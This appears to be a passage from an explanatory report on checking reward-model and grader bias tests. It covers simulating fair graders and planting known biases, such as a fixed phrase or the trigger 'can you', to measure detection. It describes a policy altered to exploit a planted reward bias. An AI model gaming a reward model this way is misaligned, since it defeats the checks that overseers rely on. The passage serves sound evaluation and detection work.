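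The simulations also show what result to expect from a fair grader. In that example, 95% of the partial correlations would fall between about 0.12 and 0.31. A value of 0.22 from real data is therefore no evidence of bias, even though its p-value is tiny. The grader that adds 0.2 points per unit of length would give about 0.36. The comparison is only as reliable as the fitted graph. Someone who simulated perfect ratings would find the expected 50 rejections and wrongly conclude that the grader was biased.

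Simulating a fair grader checks only for false alarms. To check for missed faults, a developer can add a known bias to the recorded scores, such as 0.2 points per unit of length, and see how often the test detects it. The added bias should be about the smallest that would matter in practice.

| Simulated fair data | Planted bias | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| rejects about 5% of the time | usually detected | a rejection on real data counts against the graph, and a pass counts for it |
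| rejects too often | usually detected | a rejection means little |
| rejects about 5% of the time | usually missed | a pass means little |

A developer can also plant the bias before training the reward model, which tests the training method as well. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in their training data. They then added it at random to between 5% and 50% of new responses, and used the reward model to select the best of 8 or 64. If the reward model ignored the phrase, the selected responses would contain it about as often as the others. Their reward model came closer to this than an ordinary one did.

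Hahm and colleagues used their planted keyword to test a detector that looks for prompts whose responses fall into two distinct groups with different rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered policy and only 2 for an ordinary one, and the most common word pair in the flagged prompts was the trigger, "can you". Because the researchers had planted the bias, they could tell which flags were false. The detector had a false-positive rate of 56% in identifying the affected prompts, so they don't consider it practical yet.

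Planted biases are usually simpler than real ones. A real bias toward confident-sounding prose, for example, may be harder to detect than a planted bias toward a fixed phrase. A test that detects a planted bonus for length can also miss a real length bonus if another effect cancels it. It therefore helps to plant several kinds of bias, including one that reverses between types of prompt.
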